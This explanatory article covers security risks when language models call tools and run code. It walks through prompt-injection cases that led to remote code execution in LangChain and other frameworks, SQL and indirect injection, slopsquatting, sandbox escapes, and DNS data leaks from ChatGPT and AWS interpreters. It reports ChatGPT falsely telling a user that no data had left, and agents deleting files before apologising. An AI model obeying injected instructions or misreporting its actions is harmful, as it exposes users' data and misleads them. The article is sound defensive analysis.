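*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on easy tasks, but also on hard ones where the model needed the tool. Having models reason first could be even worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and that of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models wrote that they were going to call a tool, but almost never produced a valid call.

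Making a tool available can lower a model's answer rate even if the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models were given questions with and without an unnecessary tool available. Their combined answer rate fell from 98.2% to 63.5% with the tool. The effect varied a lot between models and subjects, so the combined figure isn't a good guide to any one model or subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so in at least 68.8% of trials it neither called the tool nor answered the question.

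Many tests of tool use would miss this. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, for instance, a model given irrelevant tools passes if it calls none of them, even if it only explains that they are irrelevant. By that standard, Flash-Lite behaved correctly in about 92% of trials, but it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions.

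## How outside text becomes running code

An unnecessary or badly worded tool call usually costs the user some time or a right answer. If the tool runs programs, a bad call can also do damage, especially when an outsider has influenced the text that the model turns into code. Harmful code has four main sources:

| Source | Who controls the text | Missing check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
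| A malicious user | The person typing the question | Whether the code fits the tool's purpose | Access to the application's server and its other users' data |
| Instructions in a document or tool result | Whoever wrote the document | Whether the action is part of the user's request | Whatever the user's tools can reach |
| An invented package name | The model picks the name, and an attacker registers it | Whether the package is the genuine one | Code running on the machine of anyone who installs it |
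| An ordinary model error | Nobody | Whether the program does what the user wanted | Nothing, though the user may lose data |

### A calculator that ran any program

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a maths website where a visitor enters a problem, a model writes code to solve it, and the website runs the code and displays the result. An attacker could word the problem so that the model writes code to encrypt the website's database or print its contents.

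LangChain, an open-source library for building applications around language models, had this flaw in a tool named `llm_math`, which NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes. If a user asked for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers, LangChain put the question into a prompt template, and the model wrote Python code to answer it. LangChain then passed the code to `exec`, a Python function that runs text as a program. The answer was 12 or 20, depending on whether the model started the sequence at 0 or 1.

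The template was supposed to keep the model to mathematics, but no software checked that it did. NVIDIA's security team gave the tool an instruction instead of a maths problem, and the model passed on Python code that the team had written. The team's code only displayed the contents of a file, but nearly any other Python program would have run too, so the tool gave strangers remote code execution.

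NVIDIA explains the mistake in terms of a trust boundary, the line between text a system has to check and text it can rely on. LangChain's developers had treated the user's question as untrusted and the model's code as trusted. But the user could largely control the code, so the code needed at least as much checking as the question.

LangChain received the first public report of the flaw on 30 January 2023 and two more in February. It still had no fix at the end of March, so NVIDIA requested a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) appeared on 5 April and lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. According to NVIDIA, version 0.0.141 had a fix for the method its team used.

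The flaw's severity score of 9.8 out of 10 describes the worst case, in which strangers can reach the tool over a network. Someone who used `llm_math` alone on a laptop was in much less danger, unless they pasted in a question somebody else had written.

### The expression evaluator also needed a fix

LangChain's developers replaced `exec` with NumExpr, a Python library that evaluates numerical expressions. In the later code, the model writes a one-line expression such as `37593 * 67`. The code lets the expression use pi and e but blocks access to the program's other global variables.

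NumExpr called Python's `eval` on the text it received, so an expression could do more harm than its seemingly restricted language suggests. Unlike `exec`, which runs whole programs, `eval` computes the value of a single expression, but that expression can call functions and so do much more than arithmetic. Hiding the names of dangerous functions doesn't prevent this, because even a number in Python is linked to its type, and an expression can follow such links to other parts of the interpreter.

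GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) records the consequence: in LangChain 0.0.245, a remote attacker could run arbitrary code through NumExpr.

According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, its developers responded in version 2.8.5 by adding a function to validate expressions, because many projects seemed to be using the library on text from users. They also added a filter that rejects double underscores, colons, semicolons and nearly all access to an object's attributes. The filter initially rejected some numbers in scientific notation too, so they loosened it in version 2.8.6.

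LangChain's own patch, in version 0.0.308, made NumExpr an optional dependency. This protected people who didn't need the calculator, but those who did still had to install NumExpr, and LangChain's code doesn't require a version with the filter. Each project had probably relied on the other for safety. LangChain's developers used NumExpr as a calculator, while NumExpr's developers had expected formulas to come from programmers rather than strangers.

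LangChain has since deprecated the old calculator. Its suggested replacement uses an ordinary tool call, but still passes the expression to NumExpr.

GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) reports that PALChain, LangChain's version of PAL, also passed the model's code to `exec`. A smaller language wouldn't have helped here, because PALChain needs to run whole programs.

### LLMSmith

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched for similar flaws in LangChain and ten other frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build applications around models. They wrote a program, LLMSmith, that traces function calls backwards:

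1. It starts from a command that can run code, such as `exec` or `eval`.
2. It searches the framework's files for functions that call this command.
3. It looks for functions that call those functions, and so on.
4. It stops when it reaches a function that application developers use directly.

One of LangChain's call chains connects `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, a function for answering questions about a table, to `exec`. A developer could easily use the function without realising this.

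LLMSmith analysed only the files that might be part of a chain, so it found 51 chains in under a minute. PyCG, an existing tool that maps a project's function calls, found 13. After more than 24 hours, it had produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex, another large framework.

LLMSmith traces calls but doesn't follow the data, so a chain it finds doesn't prove that an outsider can run code. The team checked the chains by hand and found that 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. In some of the others, an outsider couldn't control the text that reached the command, or the framework ran the code in isolation.

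These chains led to 20 flaws, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the flaws, and the team's discoveries received 13 CVE numbers. In 11 cases, the framework ran the model's code without any check. One of these cases involved another calculator, this one in the Griptape framework. Another of the 20 flaws bypassed LlamaIndex's fix for an earlier flaw.

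Liu and colleagues then tested 51 public web applications. They first checked which ones could run code, because a model without an interpreter may generate a plausible output anyway. They gave each application three tasks that a model can hardly do by generating text alone, such as computing the hash of a random string. Twenty applications got at least two right.

The attacks worked on 17 applications. Sixteen of these ran the team's code, and the other allowed an attack on its database. On 14, the team could take lasting control of the server, and on four of those it could get full administrator rights. For seven of the 16, the team needed no special technique to get past the model's instructions or the application's protections.

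The attacks worked on 17 of the 51 applications, or one in three. That rate doesn't apply to applications in general, because the team had looked for ones that seemed likely to be vulnerable. But the 51 also included 13 that didn't work properly and another 10 that couldn't run code. The attacks worked on 17 of the other 28.

The attacks worked on 58.3% of applications with published source code and 11.1% of the rest. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to attackers being able to read the code. That must help, but they also selected the open applications for containing a vulnerable function. They chose the closed ones from descriptions, and nine of those 27 turned out to be unable to run code.

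Long prompts may also have protected some applications by accident. The PandasAI framework surrounds the user's question with long instructions and details of the table. The team found that this often distracted the model from a short malicious request, though an attacker could get around it by rewording the request.

An attacker who controls a server can also harm its other users. Liu and colleagues ran a copy of an application on their own equipment and changed it so that everyone who used it received the attacker's answers. They also showed how an attacker could collect the access keys that users typed in. Users would see nothing unusual, because the application would otherwise work as before.

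### A flaw in a tool-call parser

Most flaws in open-source software that uses language models are familiar from older programs. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of security advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization were the most common flaws. Unsafe deserialization means rebuilding stored objects in a way that lets the stored data run code.

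A 2025 advisory describes a flaw in vLLM, widely used software for running language models on servers. The flaw was in the parser that turns Qwen3-Coder's tool calls into structured data. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which collects 116 flaws in software connected with language models, cites the advisory as a case of remote code execution.

Suppose the only tool is a weather service that accepts the name of a city. The service can't run code, but a flaw like this in the parser could let an outsider run code before the request reached the service, and a developer who had checked every tool would have missed it.

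### From a question to a database query

Databases had a similar problem long before language models. In ordinary SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a query written in SQL, the standard database language, and the text changes what the query does. Programmers prevent this by writing the query in advance and letting the visitor supply only values, such as a name to search for.

That defence doesn't work if a model writes the whole query. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) uses the example of an online job marketplace built with LangChain. LangChain fills in a template with the visitor's question, a description of the database's tables and a limit on the number of results. The model writes a query from this, LangChain runs it, and the model turns the results into an answer.

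If a visitor asks how many jobs in Lisbon pay more than €60,000, the model might write:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM jobs WHERE city = 'Lisbon' AND salary > 60000`

Another visitor could ask for all the other applicants' phone numbers, and the model could write an equally valid query to fetch them. The database would probably run both queries, because both come from the website's own account. Nothing checks whether this visitor is allowed to see these rows. If the website's account can also change data, a visitor might be able to edit an advert or delete a table.

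The developer can use the template to tell the model to refuse such requests, but the calculator's template didn't stop an attacker either. NVIDIA reported the flaw in LangChain's database tool in April 2023 and found that version 0.0.193 still had it. It also found a related problem in a tool for calling web services that let an attacker make the server contact an address the attacker chose.

Text stored in the database can also be dangerous. An employer could put instructions for the model in an advert, and the model would read them when LangChain returned the advert as a search result. In this design, the model then only writes an answer, so the employer could mislead the visitor but not run another query. The employer could do more damage if the model were able to make more tool calls.

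### Instructions in a document

With indirect prompt injection, the user may be the victim. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a class exercise with an agent, a model that can choose and use tools over several steps. The agent has tools for searching documents and running terminal commands. An attacker plants a document about Bulbasaur, a Pokémon character. When a user asks about Bulbasaur, the search tool returns the document, and the agent runs an unauthorised command.

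The search tool correctly returned a document about Bulbasaur, and the terminal tool is meant to run commands, but no software checked whether the command was related to the user's question. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls this trust inheritance, in which later parts of a system accept the output of earlier parts without checking it.

A code interpreter can expose the model to such instructions in its first step. The model printed the first few rows of Joe's spreadsheet of bank deposits to find the column names. If someone else had filled in a cell in those rows, the model would have read that text too. If it had then followed instructions in the cell, its next program could have used anything the interpreter could reach, including Joe's other files.

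The attacker doesn't need an account with the application or any contact with Joe, but has less control than a malicious user. The attacker usually can't see the model's response and try again, and has to guess which tools are available. The model may also ignore the instructions.

NVIDIA recommends assuming that anyone who contributed text to a model's input might control its output. For Joe's spreadsheet, that means everyone who has edited the file. Two years later, *From Prompts to Pwns*, by two members of NVIDIA's security team (Lynch and Harang, 2025), similarly warned agent developers to assume that an attacker could control the model and to be very careful about which tools it can use.

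### Package names that models invent

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published, from registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can find such a name by asking the model many programming questions, then register it and upload a malicious package. Anyone who then follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's code, which can run during installation.

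This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It needs few resources. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry and that neither reviews first-time uploads. A search for invented names on that study's scale would cost about $1,160.

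Churilov gave five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries:

| Model | Invented names, as a share of package mentions | Share of all responses with an invented name | Refusals or no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
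| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. About 3.1% of its usable answers contained an invented name.

In an earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in Churilov's test, did about as well as the commercial ones, but smaller open models may not. Churilov reused the earlier study's questions, which had been public for over a year, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

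The five models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. But at least four of the names are in a section of npm that only one organisation can use, so outsiders can't register them.

So far, attackers don't seem to be registering many of these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had a registered package about six months later. One contained malware that npm has removed, one was empty, one was a placeholder, and Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. If models mention the registered names about as often as the rest, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to one of these packages, and many of them may be harmless. An attacker would do better by choosing names that models repeat often.

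The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware. Churilov calls these natural targets, but that is less convincing for the 13 on npm, which has replaced the malware with its own placeholders, making the names hard for an attacker to take over. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone.

Checking that a package exists is not enough to prevent the attack. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names they flagged as invented were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Their examples include `pil` and `faiss`.

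These two names may not be inventions in the usual sense. In Python, `import PIL` loads a real image library, but the package to install is called Pillow. Likewise, `import faiss` is the correct import for the package faiss-cpu. Churilov counts a correct import as an invented name only if the model also gives that name in an installation command. But if the host application automatically installs whatever the code imports, correct code can still lead it to install the wrong package.

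A code interpreter may make the attack harder to notice. If a program needs a missing package, Python stops with an error, and a model that is allowed to install packages may try to install it. If nobody has registered the package's name, the installation fails and the model has to find another way. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds without the error that would have exposed the model's mistake. Churilov tested single answers rather than such sessions, so the rates could be higher or lower when a model can search a registry or react to errors.

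### Errors without an attacker

An ordinary mistake can also destroy data. Suppose Joe asks for a summary of his deposits. The model loads the spreadsheet, deletes the columns it doesn't need and saves the result under the original name. The summary is right, but the rest of Joe's records are gone. Scanning for malicious instructions wouldn't prevent this, because there are none. The host application would have to detect that the program was about to overwrite the spreadsheet when Joe had asked only for a summary.

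Even a calculator that accepts only numbers and operators can use up a server's time or memory. The exact value of 9 to the power of 9⁹, for example, has about 370 million digits, and an engine might try to compute all of them. The server needs the same limit on computation whether the request comes from a curious user or an attacker.

The damage from an ordinary error depends on where the program runs. If the host application has copied Joe's spreadsheet into a separate folder, he still has the original. But a tool that works directly on his computer, as Wolfram's Local MCP can, might change his only copy.

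## Where the code runs, and what isolation does and does not stop

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whether or not anyone has read the code. Fewer people now read it. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who judge a model's code by its results instead of inspecting it line by line. They have to run the code to get the results, so any damage happens before they can judge it.

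### The life of a run

Suppose Joe uploads a spreadsheet of his bank deposits to a chatbot built on OpenAI's hosted interpreter. The service creates a container, the environment where his programs will run, or reuses one that is still active from earlier in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a container has 1 GB of memory by default and up to 64 GB if the developer chooses. OpenAI automatically copies every file in the model's input into the container. If Joe also attached his tax return, a program meant only to add up his deposits can open that too.

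The program may also need an access key, for example to fetch Joe's latest transactions. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that generated code can read any key inside its environment. Keeping the key in a secure store doesn't help if the developer copies it into the sandbox. OpenAI recommends a broker, a separate program outside the sandbox that adds the key to approved requests. In the version that OpenAI's *Shell* describes, the model and its code have only a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`. The code can't steal the real key, but it can still use it, for example to make payments if the key allows them.

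OpenAI handles keys differently in the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase with access to the network and any secrets the developer has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the model starts work, and the model then works offline by default. But packages are also installed during setup, so a malicious one would have access to both the secrets and the network.

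A service needs limits on both time and memory to stop programs that use too much of either. The number 9 to the power of 9⁹ takes up only about 150 MB, which fits in OpenAI's smallest container, but Python would need a very long time to calculate it. *Code execution tool* documents a similar service from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the mode where programs can call other tools, that service limits each block of Python to 90 seconds. The latest version includes this limit in the tool description so that Claude can plan longer calculations.

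Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an interpreter as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Session management* describes a separate small virtual machine for each session, which AWS shuts down afterwards, clearing its memory. The three services differ in how long a session can last and what it can contact:

| Service | Lifetime | Network | Data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ends after 20 minutes without use | None by default | Deleted with the container |
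| Anthropic, for developers | Up to 30 days, with a saved copy after about 5 idle minutes | None | Kept for up to 30 days |
| AWS AgentCore | 15 minutes by default, up to 8 hours | Depends on the mode | 30-day retention policy |

If Joe goes out for lunch, his OpenAI container may expire, and he would lose any chart he hadn't downloaded. Anthropic's service would let him continue a week later, but it would also keep his bank records longer. AWS's policy is hard to interpret, because AWS promises on the same page to clean up a session's data when the session ends.

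### Six kinds of boundary

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program can do arithmetic without it, but to open a file, contact a server or start another program, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Most sandboxes control these requests, and sandboxes differ mainly in which software handles them.

The simplest sandbox is inside the programming language. The developer removes the functions that make dangerous requests and runs the program as usual.

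An operating system can also limit which folders a process may write to and which system calls it may make. The version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer relies on such rules, as does Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic tells Claude Code's users to restrict both file and network access, because either restriction can fail without the other. A program with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted disk access could change a system file to gain network access later.

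Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the tool that runs shell commands, but not its other tools for reading files. The University of Vermont warns its users that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

A container, in the usual sense, gives a program its own folders, list of processes and fixed share of memory. The container looks like a separate computer from inside, but all the containers on a machine make their system calls to the same kernel.

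gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. This second kernel runs as an ordinary process. It handles most system calls itself and uses only a limited set of the host's. An attacker would usually need one flaw to take over gVisor and another to get from there into the host.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps isolate it from the host. AWS's Firecracker makes virtual machines small enough to create one for every session. Its developers report a start-up time of about 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of less than 5 MB, not counting what the program and its kernel use.

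WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can't make system calls directly. A program can calculate in its own block of memory, but for anything else it needs a function supplied by the surrounding software. If the software supplies no function for contacting a server, for example, the program can't contact one. To run Python this way, developers compile the Python interpreter to WebAssembly, as the Pyodide project does.

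| Boundary | Shared with the host | What one flaw could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python | The whole process, including its files and keys | Everything the process can reach | Some libraries stop working |
| Process rules | The kernel, and any files the rules leave readable | Particular files, or the machine if the flaw is in the kernel | The rules are hard to get right |
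| Container | The kernel | The machine and its other containers | Little loss of speed |
| gVisor | A limited part of the kernel | The gVisor process, which has few permissions | Slower file and network use, and some programs don't run |
| Firecracker | The virtualisation software and the processor | The host, if the flaw is in the virtualisation software | Memory for an extra kernel, and suitable hardware |
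| WebAssembly | The process that runs the program | That process's memory and permissions | Python runs several times slower and needs specially built libraries |

For a small calculation like the bank problem, the start-up time matters more than any of these slowdowns. A program that opens thousands of small files would run slowest under gVisor, and a long simulation written in plain Python would run slowest under WebAssembly.

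Developers often combine isolation boundaries, and it can be difficult to find out which ones a hosted service uses. OpenAI describes its container as a fully sandboxed virtual machine, though engineers normally use "container" and "virtual machine" for different things. A customer can't tell from that description alone whether a flaw in one kernel would expose other customers.

### Why removing functions from Python is weak

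Restricting Python is tempting because it needs no new infrastructure. A developer could remove `open`, the function that opens files, and run the program with the rest of Python unchanged.

But in Python, removing the name `open` doesn't remove the function it refers to, which stays in memory because the interpreter and its libraries still use it. Python also lets programs inspect most of what is in memory, so, as with NumExpr, a restricted program can sometimes follow the links between objects to a function that the developer thought was gone.

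Libraries can provide their own access to files and the network. The pandas library, for example, can read a file or a web address without the program calling `open`. A developer could remove pandas, but the interpreter would then be much less useful for spreadsheets. Reviewing every library is a large job. AWS's interpreter includes more than 270 outside packages, according to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), a report from the security company BeyondTrust. Many Python libraries also contain machine code compiled from C, and a memory error there could let an attacker bypass Python's rules.

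Python's developers gave up on this approach. In 2003 they disabled `rexec`, Python's built-in module for restricted execution, because it had flaws they couldn't readily fix. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, later spent three years on a similar project, pysandbox. In 2013 he called it broken by design and recommended running the whole Python process in an external sandbox.

A language can contain code better if its designers expect hostile programs from the start. Web browsers have run strangers' JavaScript for decades, though the major ones also put web pages in restricted processes rather than rely on the language alone. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Claude's first analysis tool, released in October 2024, ran JavaScript in the user's browser. Its successor runs Python and shell commands in a container on a server.

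Removing functions is still worthwhile as a precaution against accidents, because a program with an ordinary bug is unlikely to search Python's memory for a missing function. Chen and colleagues limited which modules a model's programs could import in order to prevent accidents such as deleting a folder.

### Two leaks through name lookups

A sandbox can isolate a program perfectly from the host and still let it send data out. Researchers found this problem in the hosted interpreters of ChatGPT and AWS. Both blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed domain name lookups, which a program can use to send data.

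To contact a server by name, a program first uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The program sends the name to a nearby server, which may pass the request on until it reaches a server chosen by the name's owner. The owner therefore receives any data the program has put into the name, and can send data back in the reply. Each lookup carries only a short piece of text, but that is enough for a password or a diagnosis.

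In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point used a single malicious prompt to make ChatGPT send out parts of a conversation in this way. An attacker could publish the prompt as a productivity tip or build it into a custom GPT.

The researchers demonstrated the leak with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results, which included the patient's name, and described some symptoms. The researchers' server received the name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it hadn't.

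When a GPT sends data to an outside service, ChatGPT normally shows the destination and the data and asks for approval. The lookups came from the container, so they didn't trigger this check. Anything in the conversation could leak, not just uploaded files, because a model can write it into its code. The researchers could also send commands into the container and get the results back without either appearing in the chat.

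According to Check Point Research, OpenAI confirmed that it had already found the underlying problem on its own, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

AWS took longer, seven and a half months, to close a route out of AgentCore's Sandbox mode. On 1 September 2025, Kinnaird McQuade of BeyondTrust reported that programs in this mode, which AWS then described as having no external access, could look up names on the public internet. AWS reproduced the problem within three days and deployed a fix on 1 November, but withdrew it that month. In December it decided to change the documentation instead, and the documentation now promises only limited network access. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April.

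AWS said publicly that the service was working as expected, though it also gave the problem a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Programs in Sandbox mode need to reach Amazon's S3 storage, and they use name lookups to find it. That explains why AWS allowed some lookups, but not why programs could look up every name on the internet.

AWS recommended VPC mode for complete isolation. In this mode, the interpreter connects to a private network that the customer controls. But Gebala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* reports that VPC mode still leaked name lookups in April 2026. Consistent with this, BeyondTrust advises customers who use VPC mode to add a firewall for name lookups. The private network lets customers block these lookups, but they have to set up the block themselves.

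Neither team reported breaking out into the host or reaching another customer's session. AWS uses Firecracker, and BeyondTrust praised its isolation. A stronger boundary around the machine wouldn't have prevented either leak.

### Destinations that the rules allow

Some programs need the internet, so developers often limit them to a list of approved addresses, called an allowlist. OpenAI warns developers to include only addresses that attackers can't use to receive data. This is hard to do, and even OpenAI's example allowlist includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and upload files.

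Security researcher Johann Rehberger found a similar problem with Claude. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, the sandbox could contact Anthropic's own file storage service. Hidden instructions in a document could make Claude save the user's data to a file and upload it to the attacker's account on that service. The allowlist permitted the upload because it checked only the destination's address, which was the same for the user's account and the attacker's.

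Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* acknowledges that hidden instructions could make Claude leak data from prompts, projects and connected services. Users can turn off network access, which Anthropic says removes this risk entirely. But the same page says MCP connections still work when network access is off. If a user has connected their email through MCP, for example, an email could carry their bank records out of the conversation without using the sandbox's network.

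The page also gives two different defaults for network access on Claude's Team plan. One is off, and the other is on for package managers, the services that programs use to download packages. An administrator who wants network access off should check the setting itself. Allowing only package managers is a sensible compromise for many teams, but it still lets a program install a malicious package with a name that a model invented.

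### Permissions in the cloud

A program can do damage without sending anything to an outsider. A custom AgentCore interpreter runs with a role that determines what it can use in the customer's AWS account, according to AWS's *Resource management*. In its demonstration, BeyondTrust used the interpreter's role to list the files in an account and read invented customer records and access keys.

The default role in AWS's starter toolkit was far too broad for an interpreter. It could read all of the account's S3 storage and every secret in its password store, and had full access to DynamoDB, a database service. One reason interpreters can get such broad access is that they can use roles intended for other parts of AgentCore. One of those parts connects agents to outside services and may need passwords that a simple calculation doesn't.

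Closing the DNS leak didn't change these permissions. Full access to a database normally includes permission to delete its tables, so an ordinary bug could still destroy a company's records from inside a secure sandbox with no internet connection. The remedy is to give the code a role that can read only the files the task needs. AWS also offers a ready-made interpreter with its most restrictive settings.

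### What remains between runs

Anthropic promises that users of the Claude app never share a sandbox. Developers who build their own applications have to keep their users separate themselves, because they decide which container each request goes to. If a developer sends every customer's request to the same container to save start-up time, one customer's program could open another customer's spreadsheet, even if the provider's isolation works perfectly. OpenAI tells developers to use separate environments for users who mustn't share data.

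An attack can also persist in one user's container. Suppose Joe opens a spreadsheet on Monday, and hidden instructions in it make the model alter a script in the container. On Thursday he returns to the same container with a harmless file, and the model runs the altered script on it. Scanning Thursday's file wouldn't reveal the attack. Anthropic's service for developers can restore a container's files for up to 30 days, so the altered script could run weeks later. Using a new container for each task prevents this, but the model then has to load the data again.

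Some developers give a model two places to run code, such as Anthropic's sandbox and a tool that runs commands on their own computer. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes confuses the two, and suggests adding an instruction that explains the difference. The instruction should help, but a command meant for the sandbox may still run on the developer's computer, so the tool there needs its own sandbox.

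### Wolfram's kernels and cloud

In Wolfram's products, the kernel is the program that evaluates Wolfram Language code, and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. A Wolfram kernel can do most of what Python can. `Import` reads files and web pages, `DeleteFile` deletes files, `URLRead` sends web requests, and `RunProcess` starts other programs. `TimeConstrained` and `MemoryConstrained` limit how long a calculation runs and how much memory it uses, but they don't restrict which files it can open.

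A host application that searches the model's code for dangerous commands before running it can miss some, because a Wolfram Language program can assemble commands from pieces of text while it runs. Removing functions from Python has the same weakness. Restrictions inside Wolfram Language also don't apply to other programs started with `RunProcess`.

With Local MCP, the kernel runs on the user's computer, usually with the user's permissions. Unless something else restricts the kernel, it can read, change or delete any file that the user could. Wolfram Research advertises Local MCP as a way to keep data and execution in the user's environment. That is good for privacy, but although Local MCP can work without an internet connection, a program it runs can normally use one if the computer is online.

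With Cloud MCP, the code runs on Wolfram Research's servers, away from the files on Joe's computer. But many customers share a cloud service, and a flaw could let one reach another's data.

Wolfram Cloud version 14.2 had such a flaw, which Tyzenhaus and Metcalf (2025) describe in *Unprotected temporary directories in Wolfram Cloud version 14.2*, a vulnerability note for the CERT Coordination Center. Users on the same cloud instance shared a directory for temporary files, with permissions that were supposed to keep their files separate. Those permissions failed briefly when a user's kernel started Java, which some Wolfram features rely on. An attacker who could roughly predict that moment might interfere with the code that Java loaded.

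A successful attacker could read other users' temporary files and possibly run code. Tyzenhaus and Metcalf classify the technical impact as total, the most serious level, though they describe what an attacker could do rather than a known attack. CERT notified Wolfram Research on 20 June 2025. In a statement dated 29 July, the company said that, to the best of its knowledge, it had patched the flaw as originally reported. The note, published on 11 November, recommends updating to version 14.2.1.

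The note doesn't cover language models or MCP, so it isn't clear whether the flaw affected code that arrived through Cloud MCP. The flaw does show that the lack of a session is weak evidence of isolation. Cloud MCP discards a user's variables after each request, but a service can do that and still keep different users' temporary files in one directory. Giving each user a separate virtual machine with its own disk would have avoided this problem.

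Someone who needs Local MCP's features can get some of the same protection by running Wolfram Engine in a virtual machine with copies of only the necessary files. Wolfram Research also lets customers evaluate code that refers to their internal data sources, so a company has to decide which data the engine can read. If a task requires only last year's sales figures, the engine's database account should be able to read only the table that contains them.

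## Tests of how interpreter agents respond to attacks

Even in a good sandbox, a program can damage or leak anything its task allows it to reach, so it matters how often a model will write and run harmful code when attacked. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are sets of test attacks with a rule for scoring each one. The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their harmful goal under that rule. Published rates range from almost zero to over 95%, partly because the scoring rules differ so much.

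### Replies, programs and files

Suppose an attacker tries to make a model delete Joe's spreadsheet of bank deposits. A test can check whether the model refuses, whether a program runs, and whether the spreadsheet is still there.

| The model's reply | The program | The spreadsheet | Did the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't delete that" | Never ran | Intact | No |
| "I can't delete that" | Ran before the reply | Gone | Yes |
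| "I've deleted it" | Stopped with an error | Intact | No, but the model tried |
| "Here is your summary" | Made the summary and deleted the file | Gone | Yes |

A test that checks only the replies gets the last three rows wrong. The second row can happen because an agent works in several turns, so it can run a program, read the result and only then apologise. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) gives this as the reason for not trusting replies, though its results tables don't show how often it happened.

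Even a record of the agent's commands can miss a successful attack. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a malicious package, which sends the user's login details to another server. The agent's record contains only an ordinary installation command and a success message, so the theft can be seen only in that server's log.

An attack can also fail without a refusal, for instance because the program crashes. In one of Ba and colleagues' tests, 42.4% of attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded, the model refused 13.1%, and the other 44.5% failed without a refusal. A low success rate may therefore come from caution, a sandbox or bad programming.

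### From reading code to running it

The first of these tests, from *CYBERSECEVAL 2* by Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), has 500 prompts that ask a model to misuse its interpreter, with 100 for each of five aims: escaping from the container, gaining higher privileges, attacking other systems, keeping access after a restart, and deceiving people. A second language model judged from each answer whether the first had complied. The team, at Meta, chose not to run any code because live attack code is risky and a test without a real interpreter is cheaper and easier to reuse.

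Models complied with 35% of the requests on average. A model counted as complying even if the escape program it wrote didn't work, so the figure measures willingness rather than damage. The judge can also make mistakes. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, notes that Bhatt and colleagues reported no measure of agreement between judges.

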